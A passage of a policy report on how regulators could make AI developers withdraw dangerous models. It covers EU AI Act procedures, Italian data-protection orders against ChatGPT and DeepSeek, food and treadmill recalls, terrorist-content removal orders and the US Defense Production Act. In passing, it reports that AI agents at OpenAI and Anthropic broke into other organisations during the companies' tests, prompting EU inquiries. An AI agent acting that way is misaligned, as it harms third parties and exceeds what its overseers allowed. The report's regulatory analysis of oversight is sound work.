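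Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93 faces a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Recital 169*, a part of the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also lists this failure among the infringements that fines should punish. This report therefore classes an Article 93 "request" as a withdrawal order.

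A fine does not take the model offline, however. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion would risk at most €600 million. If leaving the EU market would cost it €400 million and it saw a 50% chance of the maximum fine, it would expect to lose €300 million by refusing, less than by obeying. Penalties that grow with each day of disobedience would change that calculation. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, pointed out that both the Act and the Commission's draft procedural rules mention such penalties without specifying when the Commission may impose them or how large they can be. The final rules also left both points unspecified.

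Voluntary promises can still affect the size of a fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take into account what a provider has promised under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code but Meta has not.

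### From suspicion to withdrawal

An ordinary case would probably begin with a request for information. Article 91 of the AI Act requires the Commission to state the request's legal basis and purpose and to set a deadline. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. Article 92 also allows it to evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, without first requesting information.

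A "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts can trigger such an investigation, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Article 90 lets the panel send one when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The AI Office can start an evaluation without an alert and does not have to act on one it receives.

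The AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it evaluates a model. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Board met on 18 November and expected to meet next in early March. In an emergency, officials would therefore have to consult it between meetings.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), which sets the procedural rules, lets the Commission require a company to give evaluators source code, model weights and access to the servers that host the model. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would show what the evaluators are doing.

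Article 94 of the Act gives model providers the procedural rights that manufacturers have under EU product-safety supervision. An authority must give the provider at least ten working days to comment before it takes a measure, unless the matter is too urgent.

| Step | What the rules fix | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | A stated purpose and a deadline | How long the deadline is |
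| Evaluation | Consultation of the Board, and reasons for any demand for access | How long consultation and testing take |
| Structured dialogue | Nothing, since it is optional | Whether it happens and how long it lasts |
| Request to withdraw | At least ten working days for comments, unless urgent | How soon the developer must comply |
| Fine | Preliminary findings, then at least 21 days to answer them | When the final decision comes |

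Ten working days are at least 14 calendar days, or 336 hours, which is seven times the 48 hours a refusal added in the worked example. At $10m of harm an hour, a delay that long would result in about $3.4bn of harm, so the ordinary procedure is far too slow for a model that is already doing serious damage.

### Can Brussels act in an emergency?

The Commission gave itself a faster procedure in July. Article 5(3) of the procedural rules lets it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. It needs only a *prima facie* finding, based on how the evidence looks at first sight, that the provider has broken the Act. The rules set no minimum notice period and require no prior evaluation, so officials who already had their evidence could legally issue a decision within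 a day.

That decision is less certain to survive in court. CCIA Europe (2026), a lobby group for technology companies, argued in its response to the draft that the AI Act allows such measures only against AI systems, and that procedural rules cannot add a power missing from the law they implement. It also objected that providers would have no right to be heard, and that withdrawing a model could disable many products built on it. Uuk supported the power because failures can spread rapidly to those products. The Commission kept the power in the final text.

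CCIA Europe seems to be right that the legal basis is thin, because the Act authorises detailed procedures for evaluations and fines, and an emergency ban is much more than a procedure. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it seek withdrawal, so the interim order only allows it to do so sooner. The complaint about hearings is weaker, because Article 94 already gives providers a right to be heard, which authorities can postpone only in urgent cases. Challenging a measure in an EU court does not automatically suspend it, so a developer would have to comply while it asked for a suspension.

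The wording also causes difficulty when a model is dangerous even though its developer has followed the rules, because there is then no infringement on which to base an interim order. Officials might answer that the danger shows the developer has failed in its duty to reduce systemic risks. Uuk also asked for confirmation that the power covers models already in use, which the final text does not state explicitly. The power probably does cover hosted models, since the Act treats supplying a model for use as making it available. The Commission can order interim measures only before it opens proceedings for a fine, a limit that Uuk called arbitrary.

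The rules also set no expiry date for an interim measure and no deadline for reviewing one. Similarly, the American order against Anthropic applied "until further notice."

Critics say Brussels cannot act fast enough in a crisis, even where it has the legal power, and its record in related fields supports them. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case against Meta under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It announced preliminary findings about scam advertisements only on 3 December 2026, according to *Meta faces fines as EU accuses it of failing to protect Facebook* (2026). inSüdthüringen's *EU-Strafe droht* counts more than a dozen proceedings under that law and fines against only three companies. The Commission responds that its decisions have to hold up in court. That makes sense for a fine, but in an emergency officials may have to act before they can prove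 a case to that standard.

Staffing also constrains the AI Office. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported before the powers took effect that 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. The research group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 supervisory staff for general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

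The AI Act has no deadline comparable to the one hour that EU law gives platforms to remove terrorist content after an order. Unlike some bills in the US Congress, it also does not name a single official who can order a shutdown.

### What the Commission has done since August

Before August 2026, the Commission relied on companies' voluntary cooperation. In May, OpenAI offered it access to a model, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in a briefing reported by KFGO. Both companies told the Commission about break-ins by their AI agents before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

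Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which must be too late because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Some requests concerned security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Their title was "Simple request for information", but a provider that ignores one can be fined.

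On 11 September Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026) thought this was the first time the Commission had publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. The Commission was also building secure facilities to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

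The Commission at first declined to name the companies it had questioned. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, confirmed in October that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the matter a first test of the rules. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied. One likely difficulty is that most of the Act's duties concern models on the EU market, but the agents broke into other organisations during the companies' own tests.

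On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). These questions came 74 days after the first requests, but officials were investigating past incidents, not trying to stop an attack in progress, so the delay is weak evidence of how they would handle an emergency.

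By early December the Commission had announced no evaluation of a model, no Article 93 request and no fine under these rules. Uuk reported that several civil-society groups had urged EU leaders to use every step from evaluation to market removal. After the Commission fined Google €890 million under its digital competition law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. A withdrawal order against an American frontier model would probably provoke a similar reaction, so the Commission also has a political reason for caution.

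### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Defenders of the European system can answer that a government need not wait for the EU to act, because national regulators have their own interim powers. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, has used such powers against two AI developers.

On 30 March 2023 the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It relied on Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets national authorities restrict or ban such processing. The authority's president signed the order under a rule for urgent cases, leaving the board to confirm it afterwards. He objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no evident legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages. He also cited false information that ChatGPT produced about people, and a bug that had exposed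 some users' conversation titles and payment details ten days earlier.

The order did not mention switching off a model, but OpenAI could hardly run ChatGPT in Italy without processing Italians' data. The Garante announced the order on 31 March, and OpenAI blocked Italian users that day. Altman wrote that the company deferred to the Italian government, although it believed it was following privacy law. Italians could still use an OpenAI model through Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which stayed online.

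On 11 April the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain its use of data, let people object to it and add an age check at sign-up, with a stronger age-verification system to follow. OpenAI restored access on 28 April, four weeks after cutting it off. OpenAI had a clear, published list of what it had to do to restore access, which Anthropic did not have when it negotiated the return of Fable 5.

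Kreitmeir and Raschky, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. After Italy's ChatGPT block, the Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose. Their later, larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more, while experienced ones did less routine work. The effect on productivity is therefore unclear, but the workarounds show that determined users can get around a national block.

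### DeepSeek's refusal

DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. On 28 January the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind it what data they collected and where they stored it, and gave them 20 days to answer. They replied almost at once that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the answer completely insufficient and on 30 January ordered them to immediately stop processing Italian users' data.

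| | ChatGPT, 2023 | DeepSeek, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Order | 30 March, announced on 31 March | 30 January |
| Legal basis | GDPR, Article 58 | GDPR, Article 58 |
| Company's position | Disagreed but complied | Denied that EU law applied |
| Effect on access | OpenAI blocked Italian users on 31 March | The app had left Italian app stores the day before, but the website and installed copies reportedly kept working |
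| Afterwards | Access returned on 28 April | The Garante opened an investigation |

DeepSeek's legal argument was weak. The GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, even free ones, and DeepSeek had offered its app to Italians. But the Garante could do little to enforce its order against companies with no office in Italy. It could fine them, but would have struggled to collect the money. DeepSeek had also published its model's weights, so other companies could offer the same model from their own servers without sending data to China.

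Regulators can pressure intermediaries instead. In June 2025, after DeepSeek ignored a request to remove its app from German stores, Berlin's data-protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. Both companies have large businesses in Europe, so they have far more to lose than DeepSeek. Removing the app from their stores would stop new downloads there but leave DeepSeek's website available.

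### Why one company obeyed

OpenAI had a representative in Europe, paying subscribers in Italy and plans to sell across the continent. Other European authorities set up a joint task force on ChatGPT in April 2023. If OpenAI had defied Italy's order, regulators in much larger markets could have issued their own.

Obeying also cost OpenAI little. When the Garante fined it €15 million in December 2024, the company said it would appeal and that the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue during the period in question, which implies revenue of about €0.8 million. Ignoring the order could have brought a fine of €20 million or more, so even a 5% chance of that fine meant an expected loss of at least €1 million, more than the revenue at stake. OpenAI's quick compliance is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to an order covering the whole EU in 2026, when it has far more to lose there.

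In February 2025 DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea after the privacy authority there recommended it, two weeks after the company had rejected a binding order in Italy. The app returned in April. DeepSeek later gave Italy's competition authority binding commitments to warn users more clearly about false answers. These cases suggest that a developer's interest in a market can matter more than whether a regulator's demand is legally binding, but they are too few to rule out other explanations, such as how each regulator approached the company.

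The AI Act requires foreign developers to appoint a representative in Europe, which is meant to give them a presence there. The Commission can send letters to the representative, but the representative's office doesn't hold the model or the company's money.

### How far national powers fill the gap

Italy's orders show that a European regulator can act within a day. The Garante could move that quickly against ChatGPT in 2023 partly because OpenAI had no European headquarters at the time. Under the GDPR, a company with a main office in the EU deals mainly with that country's regulator. OpenAI has since made its Irish subsidiary responsible for European users' data, so Ireland's regulator now takes the lead. Italy can still act alone in exceptional cases, but only on its own territory and for at most three months. A European headquarters therefore gives regulators more leverage over a developer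 but makes it harder for a single country to issue a sudden order.

The legal grounds are also narrow. A data-protection authority can act when a company misuses personal data, but it has no obvious reason to intervene if a model helps criminals write ransomware without misusing anyone's data. National authorities also have emergency powers over AI systems under the AI Act, but the AI Office supervises systems built by the same company as the underlying model, according to Mondaq. ChatGPT and Claude are such systems, so the national powers are most useful against products that other companies have built on the underlying models.

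A national block also protects against some dangers better than others. It suited the Garante's purpose, because Italians who could not use ChatGPT could not give OpenAI new data through it. If officials feared cyberattacks, blocking Italian users would do little, since an attacker in another country could still use the model against Italian hospitals. Even an EU-wide withdrawal would not cut off an attacker outside the EU unless the developer agreed to go further than European law required.

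## Product recalls and one-hour removal orders: what older regimes show

Governments have sought the withdrawal of very few AI models, so it is hard to compare voluntary cooperation with binding duty from AI cases alone. Regulators in other fields have much more experience with withdrawals. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long asked companies to recall dangerous food, and since 2011 it has also been able to order them to. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can order a recall only after a slow legal process, so it usually negotiates. European authorities ask websites to remove terrorist material, and since June 2022 they can also order its removal within an hour.

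### Food: a power the FDA hardly uses

Before 2011 the FDA generally had to rely on manufacturers' voluntary recalls or get a court order, as the FDA told Congress in its report for the 2018 fiscal year. Infant formula was the exception. The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 let the agency order recalls of other foods itself. Officials need a "reasonable probability" that a food is adulterated or fails to declare a major allergen, and that it will cause serious harm or death. FDA's *Annual Report on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority* describes the steps:

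1. The agency gives the company a chance to stop distribution and recall the food voluntarily.
2. If the company doesn't do so in time, the agency can order it to stop distribution immediately and to tell others in the supply chain to stop.
3. The company can ask for an informal hearing, which must take place within two days of the order.
4. The agency then orders a recall with a timetable, or changes or cancels its first order.

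The FDA began the mandatory recall process twice in 2013, over pet food containing salmonella and over a dietary supplement, but neither case reached a recall order. It issued its first order on 3 April 2018, against Triangle Pharmanaturals, whose powdered kratom, a plant product, had tested positive for salmonella. The company had ignored a request for a voluntary recall, according to Kaur and Ellison's *FDA Issues First Mandatory Recall Order* (2018). BioSpace's *Triangle Pharmanaturals refused to cooperate with FDA* reports that the FDA had ordered the company to stop distribution on 31 March, and that the company did not request a hearing in time. The agency did not use its mandatory recall power in the 2024 fiscal year.

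Officials had expected to use the FDA's mandatory recall authority rarely. According to HBW Insight's *Las Vegas Kratom Marketer Rolls Dice On FDA's Mandatory Recall Authority* (2018), they thought the threat of an order could be as effective as an order.

### What the 2017 audit found

The best evidence on whether the threat of a mandatory recall works comes from *The Food and Drug Administration's Food-Recall Process* (2017), an audit by the inspector general of the FDA's parent department, HHS. The audit examined 30 of the 1,557 food recalls reported to the FDA between October 2012 and May 2015, when the agency could already order recalls. All 30 were voluntary. Companies took a median of 29 days and a mean of 57 to start a recall after the FDA learned of a possible danger. The fastest started nine days before the FDA knew, and the slowest took 303 days.

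The auditors chose the 30 recalls partly because of warning signs such as long delays, and the FDA considered all of them to be among its most complex, so these figures do not describe a typical recall. The delays also include the time officials spent investigating, so they overstate how long companies took to respond to a request. Without a similar audit from before 2011, nobody can tell from these numbers whether the new power made recalls faster.

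The 30 recalls show that a power to order recalls does not guarantee quick voluntary ones. The FDA could not order a recall until its scientists had finished a health hazard evaluation, a formal assessment of how much harm the product might do. In 12 of the 30 recalls the company acted before that evaluation was ready, and the scientists finished it a median of 111 days after the FDA first learned of the possible danger. Some staff thought the law required "water tight" evidence, while others thought less was enough. Companies also delayed the evaluations by responding slowly to requests for information.

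The threat of an order seems to have worked well when the FDA had already completed its evaluation. It had done so before it wrote to USPlabs, the supplement maker in the second 2013 case, and the company began its recall three days after receiving the letter. By contrast, nSpired Natural Foods took 161 days to agree to recall nut butters containing salmonella, which made at least 14 people ill, and the FDA had still not finished its evaluation by then. Two cases prove little, but a company has less reason to fear an order that officials cannot yet issue.

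The companies' own view of the danger also mattered. A smoked salmon producer recalled its fish four days after the FDA reported positive tests for listeria. Nutrex Research, the company behind the 303-day delay, disputed that its supplement was illegal and gave away free samples for more than eight months after the FDA's warning. Companies could also break voluntary promises. The owner of a cheese company, Oasis Brands, agreed to halt distribution temporarily, then shipped cheese he knew had tested positive for listeria. He was later sentenced to 15 months in prison.

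### Peloton refuses a recall

The CPSC has less power to act quickly than the FDA. To order a recall, it must first offer the company a formal hearing, and in urgent cases it can sue. Almost all CPSC recalls are therefore voluntary, according to the *Washington Post*, quoted in Pelo Buddy's *CPSC US Consumer Product Safety Commission Issues Warning*.

Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act also restricts what the agency can say in public. The agency must normally give a manufacturer 15 days' notice before releasing information that identifies the manufacturer's product, and take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is fair and accurate. It can shorten the notice period if it finds that public safety requires this, but it must still publish the manufacturer's comments if the manufacturer asks.

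Both limits mattered in 2021, when the exercise company Peloton refused to recall its Tread+ treadmill. Peloton had received reports since December 2018 of people and objects being pulled under the back of the machine. In March 2021 it disclosed that a child had died. By mid-April it was resisting a CPSC request for a recall, according to WFTV's *Peleton fighting CPSC request to recall treadmill*. The agency also subpoenaed the child's name and the family's contact details. Peloton had asked for the subpoena and complied with it, according to the trade publication Product Safety Letter. Companies sometimes prefer an order, perhaps because handing over private information is easier to defend when the law requires it.

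On 17 April the CPSC warned households with small children or pets to stop using the Tread+. It knew of 39 incidents, including the death. The agency had to include Peloton's reply that the warning was "inaccurate and misleading". That day Peloton (2021) told customers there was "no reason to stop using the Tread+" as long as they followed the instructions. Good Morning America reported that the company also denied trying to delay the announcement and said it had only wanted to correct errors.

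Peloton refused for another 18 days. Bank of America lowered its target price for Peloton's shares because of the dispute, according to Fortune (2021). More than 30 further incidents came to light. On 5 May the company and the agency jointly announced what the CPSC (2021) called a voluntary recall, with full refunds and an end to sales. The agency's acting chairman, Adler (2021), wrote that the recall had taken "weeks of intense negotiation". Peloton's chief executive apologised for the company's first response to the request, the National Law Review reported.

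In January 2023 Peloton agreed to pay a civil penalty of $19,065,000, according to CPSC's *Peloton Agrees to Pay $19 Million Civil Penalty* (2023). *CPSC's Civil Penalty Settlement with Peloton Has a Big Number* (2023), a commentary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, attributes $16.025m, the legal maximum, to reporting the defect late and $3.04m to distributing 38 treadmills after the recall. The second part came to $80,000 for each machine. None of the penalty was for refusing the recall request, because Peloton had no duty to accept it.

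The case is therefore a fairly good test of a request that is not backed by a quick order. Peloton gave in, but it is unclear how much the public warning, the new incidents, its investors or the possibility of a lawsuit contributed. Members of Congress thought section 6(b) had been an obstacle, and within days of the warning Senator Richard Blumenthal and two House members announced bills to repeal it.

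A public warning would probably protect people less well against a dangerous AI model than against a dangerous treadmill. Parents who heard the warning could unplug the treadmill. If officials warned that a model helps attackers break into hospital networks, the hospitals could not switch the model off, and the attackers would learn which model to try.

### Terrorist content: referrals and one-hour orders

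European authorities have two ways to get terrorist material taken down. In a referral, they report a post to the company that hosts it, and the company decides whether the post breaks its own rules. Europol, the EU's police agency, has made referrals since 2015. Regulation 2021/784 added removal orders, which give the company one hour from receipt to delete the material or block it throughout the EU.

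The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024) gives official counts for the whole EU, as does a later Commission evaluation summarised in The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism*. heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office* (2026) gives the German police's figures. WODC's *Evaluation of Implementation Act on the Regulation on Terrorist Content Online* (2026), a study for the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, covers the Netherlands.

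| Place and period | Removal orders | Response to orders | Referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, to December 2023 | At least 349 | Ten missed the one-hour deadline, all at one company | At least 14,615 from July 2023 |
| EU, July 2023 to October 2026 | More than 3,400 | 92% led to removal, as of April 2025 | Almost 190,000 |
| Germany, 2025 | 245 | Companies failed to carry out 0.8% | About 29,792, with over 90% compliance |
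| Netherlands, 2024 and 2025 | About 330 | Companies met the deadline in almost all cases | None, since the authority uses only orders |

The Commission reported that voluntary cooperation had produced some results before the regulation, but that few companies took part. After the regulation came into force, companies also responded better to referrals, although it contains no rules on them. When companies ignored referrals for propaganda by Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, German police sent removal orders in October 2023, and the companies then blocked access to the material.

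In 2025 the police issued 245 removal orders, down from 482 in 2024, while their referrals rose from 17,045 to almost 30,000. *Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online* (2026), from Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator that can fine companies for disobeying orders, attributes the fall in orders to companies removing more material after a referral. This fits the idea that companies cooperate because they know an order may follow. But other changes may also have contributed. Europol launched a shared system for sending referrals and orders in July 2023, and the Digital Services Act gave companies separate reasons to deal with illegal posts.

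The German compliance rates for referrals and orders are not directly comparable, because police usually send a referral first and many orders therefore concern material that a company has already declined to remove. A compliance rate of over 99% in those harder cases suggests that orders achieve a good deal more than referrals alone. But referrals also cover crimes other than terrorism, and police may reserve orders for material that is clearly illegal. The Dutch authority drops about three-quarters of the content it flags because the material does not clearly meet the legal definition of terrorist content or is already gone.

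Dutch evaluators found that the main delay came before the company received an order. Staff at the issuing authority first had to assess the material, do the paperwork and check with the police that removal would not disrupt an investigation. The one-hour rule limits only the time the company takes after receiving the order. The evaluators recommended that the Netherlands consider adding non-binding referrals, partly because they can be faster. Opponents worry that referrals leave a private company to decide what is lawful.

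Orders can also be wrong. In Germany, six of the 245 orders in 2025 were challenged, and all six challenges succeeded. The error rate was therefore at least 2.4%, since other mistakes may have gone unchallenged. The Dutch evaluators found no sign of systematic over-removal, but nobody had objected to a Dutch order, so no court had checked how the authority applied the law. The EU's fundamental rights agency, FRA, found that moderation by authorities and platforms can fall disproportionately on Muslims and Arabic speakers. The German article *Neue Strategie* reports that FRA also warned that companies may delete lawful posts to be safe.

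### Does a reserve power make voluntary action work?

Defenders of a power that regulators seldom use usually argue that companies agree to requests because they know an order can follow. This argument resembles the model of legislative threats discussed earlier, except that the regulator can already issue the order without a new law.

The small number of FDA orders does not prove that companies recall food because the FDA can order them to. Orders would also be rare if companies were acting for other reasons, such as fear of lawsuits or of losing customers, as they often did before 2011. They would be rare, too, if officials were slow to use the power, which the audit suggests was part of the explanation. Better evidence comes from companies that changed their minds once an order became likely, as USPlabs apparently did, and from the companies that began to act on German referrals.

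Anthropic's refusal to withdraw Fable 5 shows that even a strong threat can fail. One difference from food recalls is that the FDA has to follow published steps, so a company that receives its letter can look up the legal standard, what the agency may do next and how to contest it. Anthropic had 90 minutes and an oral account of the evidence, and officials were about to use export-control law in an untested way. It may well have doubted that an order would follow for these reasons.

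We can use the earlier formula to estimate what a reserve power might be worth. Suppose the power makes developers nervous enough to comply more often, raising compliance from 80% to 95% for well-founded requests and from 30% to 60% for mistaken ones. Suppose it also cuts the delay after a refusal from 48 hours to 12. If a dangerous model does $100m of harm an hour, the expected loss is $230m from danger (0.5 × 100 × (4 + 0.05 × 12)) and $120m from false alarms (0.5 × 0.6 × 400). The total is $350m, compared with $740m under purely voluntary cooperation and $400m under a duty to comply with every demand.

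At $10m of harm an hour, though, the reserve power costs $143m and pure goodwill only $128m. As with pure goodwill, the advantage over duty disappears if officials respond to every refusal with an order, which would raise the total cost at $100m an hour to $430m. A reserve power is therefore most useful when officials treat a refusal as a reason to recheck their evidence.

### How far the comparison carries over to AI

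A hosted model differs from both food and online posts in ways that affect speed and cost.

| | Food or a treadmill | An online post | A hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may remain after the company acts | Stock in shops and products in homes | Copies on other sites | Copies run by cloud partners |
| Who loses from a mistaken withdrawal | The maker, shops and buyers | The person who posted it and its readers | The developer, its users and businesses that built on the model |
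| What it takes to reverse | New sales, and new stock if the old was destroyed | Restoring the post | Switching the model back on |

Recalls are slow partly because somebody has to find the products. FDA staff found a supplement with undeclared allergens still on sale in three shops about 300 days after the company announced its recall. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 from its own servers, so it did not have this problem. The recall delays measured in weeks are therefore a poor guide to how fast a willing developer could act. They are more relevant to how long officials and companies argue beforehand.

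The high compliance with one-hour orders may also be misleading. A large platform loses almost nothing by deleting one video, and it has staff who handle such demands every day. Smaller hosts, which often lack staff at night, find the deadline harder. A developer told to shut down its main product within an hour would lose much more and have little practice. One-hour orders are a better guide to narrow measures, such as blocking an account that criminals are using or disabling one function. The Dutch evaluators also found that companies with no office or representative in Europe were relatively hard to reach, a problem Italy encountered with DeepSeek.

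Evidence is also harder to obtain for AI. An official can watch a terrorist video and a laboratory can test cheese for listeria, but officials and developers can disagree for weeks about what a jailbreak allows an attacker to do. This makes AI cases more like those of Nutrex, which disputed that its product was illegal, and Peloton, which blamed customers for ignoring its instructions. Both resisted longer than the salmon producer, which had a positive test result.

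The most useful part of the food regime for such disputes may be the hearing within two days. The FDA can stop distribution first and hear the company's objections soon afterwards, whereas the public waited more than 18 days for Fable 5 to return. In the earlier example, a mistaken withdrawal cost $400m. If that represented 18 days offline, and a hearing revealed the mistake after two, the cost would fall to about $44m. A duty to comply would then be better than relying on goodwill once a dangerous model did about $3m of harm an hour, instead of $29m. This assumes officials could judge the technical evidence in two days, which would be difficult unless they had tested the model before issuing the order.

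## The Defense Production Act and other emergency economic powers

Congress has given the FDA the power to order food recalls, but it has passed no similar law for AI models. American officials who want to order a withdrawal must therefore adapt a power meant for something else, as the Commerce Department did with export controls in June 2026. The best-known candidate is the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. In February 2026, the Pentagon reportedly threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply a model rather than withdraw one.

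### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

Anthropic's $200m Pentagon contract barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", which conflicted with both restrictions.

Hegseth threatened to blacklist Anthropic when he met its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February, according to two people with direct knowledge cited in Michigan Public's *Hegseth threatens to blacklist Anthropic over 'woke AI' concerns* (2026). Officials also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act and use the software without the company's agreement, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). They gave Anthropic until 27 February. Amodei refused, and wrote on 26 February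 that to his knowledge the two restrictions had not limited the armed forces' use of Claude, DW reported.

By Friday the administration had apparently dropped the idea of using the Act, according to Lawfare. President Trump and Hegseth instead announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. In March Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk under two other laws. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the Pentagon then gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

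Other customers could still use Claude, but the deadline gives some idea of how disruptive a withdrawal can be. The Pentagon gave itself about six months to stop using Claude, whereas Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 within hours of the June order, although they could switch to older Claude models.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. On 27 August a federal judge in California set one aside because the law behind it covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, not a company enforcing its contract in good faith. The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

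On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, and the majority held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, even if its intentions are good. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor whose lawful restrictions it dislikes. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it.

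Neither court had to decide whether the Defense Production Act could have forced Anthropic to cooperate, because the Pentagon never issued an order under it.

### What the Act lets a president do

The power officials use most often lets them place priority orders, which a company must fill before its other orders. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that, for an AI model, the government would get the same product as other customers, but ahead of them. By default, a company can refuse to supply something it does not normally sell. Priority contracts give the government no direct way to take a model away from other customers, though it could order so much capacity that none is left for them.

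The Act also gives the president a power of allocation, which lets him decide who gets particular goods, services or facilities, and on what terms, if he thinks national defence requires it. During the Korean War, officials used this power to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. They have barely used it since, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, cited by Rozenshtein.

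A third power lets officials demand information. President Biden used it in his 2023 executive order on AI to make developers report on the training of powerful models, safety test results and the protection of model weights. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A new reporting rule could not take a model offline, but it could give officials evidence before they approached a developer. That could spare them some of the delay the FDA faced when food companies were slow to answer its questions.

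The president can also sponsor voluntary agreements among competing companies, which gain a defence against antitrust lawsuits for actions they take under an agreement. Rivals that jointly stopped selling a product might otherwise worry about being sued. Developers could use such an agreement to settle in advance how they would all respond to a jailbreak that worked on several of their models.

The president must first find that conditions may pose "a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". Trump made a finding in almost those words on 11 June 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. That finding concerned munitions and supply chains, so officials would probably need a new finding for AI.

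Most of the Act is temporary. The temporary provisions lapsed in October and November 2025, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that Congress then extended them twice, the second time to 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of the next stopgap funding law, moved the date to 11 December 2026. Trump signed the stopgap in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

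If Congress lets the Act lapse again, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone, and the allocation power lapses too. The section on voluntary agreements is permanent, so officials could still use it after losing the Act's compulsory powers.

A House committee approved a longer extension by 41 votes to none in April. The bill would keep the Act in force until 2031 but let the president use the priority powers only in a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). This limit would protect developers less than it seems to, because a president can declare a national emergency on his own. The Pentagon's threat may have made an extension harder to pass. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the Act against American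 companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

### Could an allocation order take a model offline?

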